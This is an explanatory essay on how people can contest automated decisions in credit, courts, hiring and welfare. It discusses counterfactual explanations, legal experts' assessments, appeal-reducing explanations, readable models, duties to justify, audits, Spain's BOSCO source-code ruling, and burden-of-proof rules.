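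A generally reliable model can also fail for one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The prediction looks sensible because vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see why the prediction may not fit him, if he knows enough medicine to make the connection. Freiesleben and colleagues would presumably treat his diagnosis as overlooked evidence.

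Counterfactuals are least useful for simple errors in the data. If Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it wrongly recorded a high debt-to-income ratio, the counterfactual it gives her may not mention that ratio, just as Blum's might not mention the defaults. Huang and Grote think it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people choose their own questions. Kenji could test what result the employer's model would have given if he were white, instead of waiting for the employer to tell him. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since many applicants would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also support Vredenburgh's proposal for caseworkers. A caseworker who had seen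 similar complaints could suggest the most promising questions.

The two papers agree that a single explanation chosen by the organisation is a poor basis for a challenge, and that people should be able to check their data and test alternatives. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the bank's own aims and assume that it wants to lend to people who will repay, so a good challenge helps both sides. Huang and Grote instead treat the relationship as adversarial, since an organisation may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. They also include discrimination as a ground for challenge, which a bank could commit even while following its own principles.

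The lower standard suits most people, because they have little information. But meeting it only gets them a review. The reviewer still needs the stronger kinds of evidence to justify a reversal, so a bank could satisfy Huang and Grote's definition and still reject every complaint.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

An applicant might take her explanation to a lawyer, so it matters whether lawyers can use one. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation to experts in law and AI, collecting nine valid questionnaires and holding six follow-up interviews.

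The experts considered an imaginary loan application to a bank in the EU. A model trained on German credit data gave the customer a risk score, and the bank refused anyone who scored 0.5 or higher. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as the bank's legal adviser. They saw feature attributions from SHAP, counterfactual examples from DiCE, and rules from LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite result.

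The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' opinions on compliance were mixed and depended closely on whether an explanation would let the customer exercise her rights. The CJEU approached the question the same way in CK's case.

Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers chose them for their expertise. That expertise makes the result more worrying, because most bank customers know less about both law and software. The experts also had an easier task than a real applicant's lawyer would, since the scenario assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful.

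Researchers seldom test explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite two surveys of the field in which only about a fifth of the methods had been tested with users.

### When an explanation persuades people not to appeal

People who discuss automated decisions often see an explanation as the first step in challenging one. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). Another pointed out that an explanation might also show someone that they had no reason to appeal.

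A recent experiment suggests that this second effect can be considerable. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results, with all scores on a seven-point scale.

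| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence that the process was reliable** | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| **Emotional trust in the process** | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| **Intention to appeal** | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The general explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the specific one (0.93 points). But it only described how the AI works and contained nothing about the participant's own case, so it could hardly have helped anyone judge whether the court had decided that case correctly. According to the researchers, the explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That feeling is valuable, but a court can treat someone respectfully and still get the facts wrong.

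*Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach) also found that giving reasons makes decisions by public authorities seem fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found in experiments that people saw a smaller difference in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and co-authors found that a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor. People's sense of fairness is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a decision was right.

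### Is acceptance a success?

Fewer appeals can be good for everyone if the people who give up had no chance of winning, since an appeal takes time and often money. But suppose a court decides 1,000 cases against people and gets 100 of them wrong. Without explanations, half of the people appeal, both among those rightly decided against and among those wrongly decided against, which makes 450 hopeless appeals and 50 justified ones. If explanations persuade one in five appellants in each group to give up, the court avoids 90 hopeless appeals, but ten more people are left with a wrong decision.

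A better explanation would discourage the 450 from appealing and encourage the 50 to appeal, along with the 50 others who had good grounds but did not. The published results of the Dublin experiment do not compare right decisions with wrong ones, so they cannot show whether its explanations had this effect.

Experiments with people who use AI advice to make decisions give some reason to doubt that explanations help people catch wrong decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), explanations of individual predictions did not help participants tell when to rely on the AI. The paper also re-examines a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations had improved people's results. Those participants had become more willing to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong, and did better overall only because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

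A decision-subject is in a different position, because she may know something that is missing from the software's data. However accurate the bank's model is, Blum is the one who knows that she never had the two defaults. A letter that makes her trust the process could stop her from pointing out the error.

Organisations also have a reason to prefer soothing explanations. If a bank tried several versions of its refusal letter and kept the one that produced the fewest complaints, it might end up with the clearest letter or merely the most reassuring one. The bank could not tell which from complaint numbers alone. The success rate of appeals would not help either, because the few people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, as the UnitedHealth dispute illustrates.

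To learn whether people can use explanations to overturn wrong decisions, researchers would have to follow the people affected, including those who never complained, and check whether the decisions about them were correct. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the UK justice system, found plenty of research on efficiency and on how well the tools perform their tasks, but no study of what happened to a person whose case AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide.

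## What besides individual explanations can make decision-makers answerable?

An explanation helps only people who read it, spot the mistake and have the energy to challenge it. Karlan and Kugelberg would rather rely on other means. There are several, and some could protect Teresa Blum even if she threw the bank's letter away.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should build models that people can read from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong some of the time, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model.

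Rudin's best-known example replaces COMPAS with three rules. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

A defendant could check these rules by hand. If a 30-year-old man's file showed four previous offences, but one was his cousin's, he could show that correcting the error would change the prediction. Glenn Rodríguez, whom New York's parole board turned down in 2016, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but could not show how much it had affected his score, Rebecca Wexler reported in *Code of Silence* (2017). Readable rules also let people see choices they may want to dispute. Rudin's rules classify a 19-year-old man with a clean record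 as a likely reoffender, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

Rudin expects simple models to do well because many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In credit, the evidence is mixed. When the scoring company FICO held a contest in 2018 to explain opaque credit models, Rudin's team entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones. But when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, several beat logistic regression, the readable method that lenders commonly use. If a readable model misjudged even one more applicant in every 200, a bank with 200,000 applicants a year would make 1,000 more mistakes annually.

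Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That seems a reasonable minimum, since it would show how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

Readable models work best with tables of facts such as income and age, and are much harder to build for photographs or free text. They therefore offer little help to an applicant whose CV a language model has ranked. Even a simple formula may be readable only to specialists. Górski cites research in which banks favoured simple models but used their readability mainly for internal development and did little with it for customers.

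People who can follow a model may also check it less carefully. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. A readable model will also still refuse Blum if her file contains someone else's defaults.

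### A duty to justify the decision

Górski thinks efforts to explain models to consumers have the wrong aim. Methods such as SHAP and LIME serve developers who want to find faults in a model. In earlier studies, Górski and co-authors showed lawyers passages of text with the most influential words highlighted. The lawyers were unsure what to make of them because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments. A bank that sends a customer such output may satisfy the wording of the law without helping her. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect.

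The alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which covers the reasons that support it. Górski points out that we expect a judge to give a reasoned judgment, but we do not ask which neurons fired while the judge was thinking. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give reasons beyond the score itself.

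A proper justification would set out the facts, the applicable legal and contractual rules, and an argument leading from them to the decision. Górski also draws on European guidelines under which a controller should say which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how the profile was used in the decision. Blum would see the mistake at once if her bank wrote that its policy excludes anyone with two defaults in the past two years, that her file shows one in March and one in June, and that such borrowers often fail to repay.

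This standard has some official support. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions involving automated processing. In 2023 the authority fined a bank €300,000 after the bank's software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a high income. The bank had given him only general information about its scoring.

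The bank could write its letter after the decision and give a reason that played no part in it. The model might have refused Blum because of her postcode, and an employee could then search her file for a more respectable reason and find the defaults. Eric Loomis's judge could similarly have justified the sentence without mentioning COMPAS.

Górski's comparison with judges does not fully answer this. A judge may have hidden motives, but an appeal court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons do not support it. The bank's letter does not constrain its model, which will treat the next applicant the same way whatever the letter says. Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Language models often leave out what influenced them, so this would make it easier to produce convincing reasons that played no part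 in the decision.

A regulator could test the bank's stated policy against its other decisions. If the bank lent to 300 of the last 1,000 applicants with two recent defaults, the defaults cannot be the whole reason it refused Blum. Legislators could also make the reasons in the bank's letter binding. If the defaults turned out not to be hers, the bank would then have to approve the loan unless it had stated another sufficient ground at the time. The bank could still invent a reason, but if that reason proved factually wrong, it might have to approve the loan.

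### Audits, impact assessments and registers

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether individual rights could do much to control algorithms. They warned of a "transparency fallacy". People already agree to privacy notices they have no time to read, and a right to an explanation could similarly leave the work of policing companies to those with the least time, money and expertise. They also pointed out that algorithms can harm whole groups in ways no individual explanation reveals. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification, and rules that let organisations act on people's behalf.

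Comparing many cases can reveal bias that an explanation of a single decision would not. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software used predicted costs as a proxy for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A Black patient given a faithful explanation would have learned that her past costs were low, which was true, so she would have had nothing to dispute. The researchers found the bias by comparing thousands of patients, then worked with the vendor on a version that reduced it by 84%.

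Auditors can examine the data as well as the model. The US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people go through their credit reports with expert help. In 2013 it reported that about 5% of them had errors that could make a loan or insurance more expensive. A study like this cannot show that Blum's own file is wrong, but it gives a regulator good reason to make credit agencies match names more carefully.

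An audit can also test whether an organisation can explain its decisions. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes fraud software that handled 50,000 transactions a day for an unnamed financial company and was 98.46% accurate. When auditors asked why it had blocked a particular transaction, the company could not give an adequate answer. Pathak calculated that 23% of the software's decisions fell below a set standard of explanation, and that most of these involved more than $10,000. Pathak's own measure partly reflects whether two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, agree, so it does not show how many explanations were wrong. Still, the company had monitored the software's accuracy all year and missed the problem.

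An audit's effect depends on who orders it and who can act on its findings. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only when software largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does.

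An impact assessment is ideally done before the software affects anyone. Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire about each automated system and publish the results, and riskier systems need stricter safeguards. This forces officials to think about harm in advance. But they assess their own project, often after deciding they want it.

A public register lists the systems that an organisation uses. Journalists and campaigners can use it to work out what to ask about, though it would not show Blum why the bank refused her. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the UK government made registration compulsory earlier that year. Departments have since added entries. In Spain, Civio, which monitors public institutions, is campaigning for a compulsory national register. It has also spent years trying to examine one system.

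### BOSCO and the right to read the code

Poorer households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills, and software called BOSCO checks whether they qualify. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or a red flag, and the company has to follow the result. A refused applicant gets no reasons unless the check could not be completed. She can complain to the consumer authorities, but without knowing which condition she supposedly failed.

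Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The following year, Spain's transparency council gave it the technical specifications and test results but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that in 2019 Civio revealed significant errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. Civio told the court that BOSCO had wrongly turned down widows and had demanded that large families give a form of consent the rules did not require.

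Civio lost in two courts, where the government cited security and its intellectual property. One official warned that attackers who had seen the code might reach applicants' personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

In September 2025, Spain's supreme court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright but considered this a weak reason for secrecy, since the state had written the program to carry out a public task, not to sell it. They also accepted that disclosure could make weaknesses in the software more serious. But this is true of any program, so if it were decisive, nobody could ever see government source code. The code contained no personal data, and the government could reduce the remaining risk by requiring confidentiality.

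The government had argued that a description of how BOSCO worked was enough. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, because only the code would let someone check precisely whether the instructions matched the law. It also gave weight to the absence of stated reasons, the lack of an independent authority supervising such software, and the risk that a single error would recur in many cases.

The judges held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to the source code, and they weighed the interests in this particular case. Civio (2025) goes further than they did by presenting the judgment as applying to every public algorithm that affects citizens. Because the judgment concerns a public body's own software, it would not help Blum get her vendor's code.

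Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. It had also counted 1,266 rulings by transparency bodies that Spanish authorities had ignored between 2015 and March 2025. As Susana de la Sierra notes in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, the court did not review any individual refusal, so people whom BOSCO wrongly turned down have to bring their own claims.

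Disclosing BOSCO's code made sense because people had written its rules, so an expert can check whether a line of code matches the regulation. The code for a learned credit model mostly shows how the vendor trained it. Górski doubts that even code, weights and training data together would give a consumer anything to act on.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They suggest that an agency could use cryptography to fix its rule in advance without publishing it, then prove later that it had applied that rule to everyone. This would rule out favouritism and secret changes to the rule, but it would not show that the rule was lawful, which is what Civio wanted to know.

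### Records and the burden of proof

The measures described so far depend on someone keeping the evidence. Arkansas had lost the data behind its home-care allocations by the time recipients challenged them. Masaar observes that rejected job applicants have no record of the variables the software used, the version that assessed them or the threshold they missed. The organisation that holds those records can largely determine whether a suspicion becomes a case a court can examine.

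In Blum's case, a useful record would contain the data the bank used, the model version, her score, the cut-off, and the documents the credit officer opened. In a proposal to Colorado's regulators, Kerry Thornhill of Contestability asks for records, made at the time of the decision, of what human decision-makers considered. Such a record would make it harder for the bank to invent a justification or claim a review that never happened. But it may also encourage staff to open every document without reading it.

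Someone with the power to reverse the decision then has to review it. Colorado's review right applies only where a review is commercially reasonable. Human reviewers often miss mistakes, but they also reverse many of the refusals they examine. According to the US health-policy organisation KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. As in the UnitedHealth dispute, the appealed cases were probably stronger than average. Even so, about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, and some must have been wrong.

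Thornhill also wants to protect people from avoidable harm while they wait. This matters far more for existing support than for a new loan. The Arkansans who lost their home care during their appeals could not get back the care they had missed, even if they later won.

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Robodebt put it on welfare recipients. In a 1989 case, the EU's Court of Justice shifted it to the Danish company Danfoss, whose pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell why they earned what they did. Once women showed that they earned less than men on average across a large number of employees, the company had to prove that it was not discriminating. The same approach suits opaque software well, because the side that benefits from secrecy risks losing the case if it withholds the evidence.

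US credit law has a similar rule for data, requiring credit agencies to delete disputed entries they cannot verify. In 2022 the European Commission proposed going further by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a fault had caused the harm, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Under such rules, small deployers may be unable to prove what a vendor's software did, or may settle weak claims to avoid the expense of contesting them. Requiring some initial evidence from the claimant, as in the Danfoss case, reduces the problem of weak claims. The difficulty of proving what the software did is a reason for deployers to demand records from the vendor before buying.

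Collective complaints help people who can't afford to sue alone or don't know they have a case. The settlement with iTutorGroup covered more than 200 qualified applicants, few of whom could have shown from a single rejection that the software had an age limit. Besides paying $365,000 in compensation, the company had to train staff, adopt an anti-discrimination policy and accept monitoring. But the compensation averaged less than $1,825 per applicant, and such cases can take years.

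The EU's Platform Work Directive combines several procedural duties that companies owe to people who work through apps. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

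### Which combinations cover the whole gap

None of the five options reliably provides reasons, someone who answers and a remedy.

| | Reasons | Someone to answer | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable models** | Yes, if the deployer discloses the model | Partly; nobody can blame complexity | No | Poorly suited to text and images; no help with wrong data |
| **Duty to justify** | Yes | Yes, the deployer | Only if someone can reverse the decision | The stated reason may not be the real one |
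| **Audits, assessments and registers** | For the system, seldom for one person | Yes, if a regulator or the public follows up | Mostly for future decisions | Weak enforcement; deployers may assess themselves |
| **Disclosure of code and rules** | The rule, if people wrote it | Yes, to those who can read the code | No | Slow; tells little about learned models |
| **Procedural duties** | Indirectly, through records | Yes | Yes, through review or a collective claim | Superficial reviews; cost and delay |

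A duty to justify the decision, a reliable record and a reviewer who can reverse the decision would cover all three parts for someone who complains. Blum would learn which defaults the bank had counted, the record would show whether they were the real reason, and the reviewer could approve the loan. A readable model would make the review cheaper, because the reviewer could recalculate the result without a statistician.

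That combination does nothing for people who never complain. They need audits to find the pattern and a regulator or collective claim to act on it. When software applies written rules, as BOSCO does, publishing the code lets outsiders do some of the auditors' work. When software has learned its own rules, auditors need access to the model and to records of how it treated different people.

The two combinations still need to be linked, because a successful complaint may correct only one case, as Bradley Ledgerwood's appeal did in Arkansas. Organisations that find an error in one case could be required to look for it in others, correct those decisions and tell the people concerned. Blum's bank might then find other customers whose files contain a stranger's defaults, including some who had blamed themselves for being refused.
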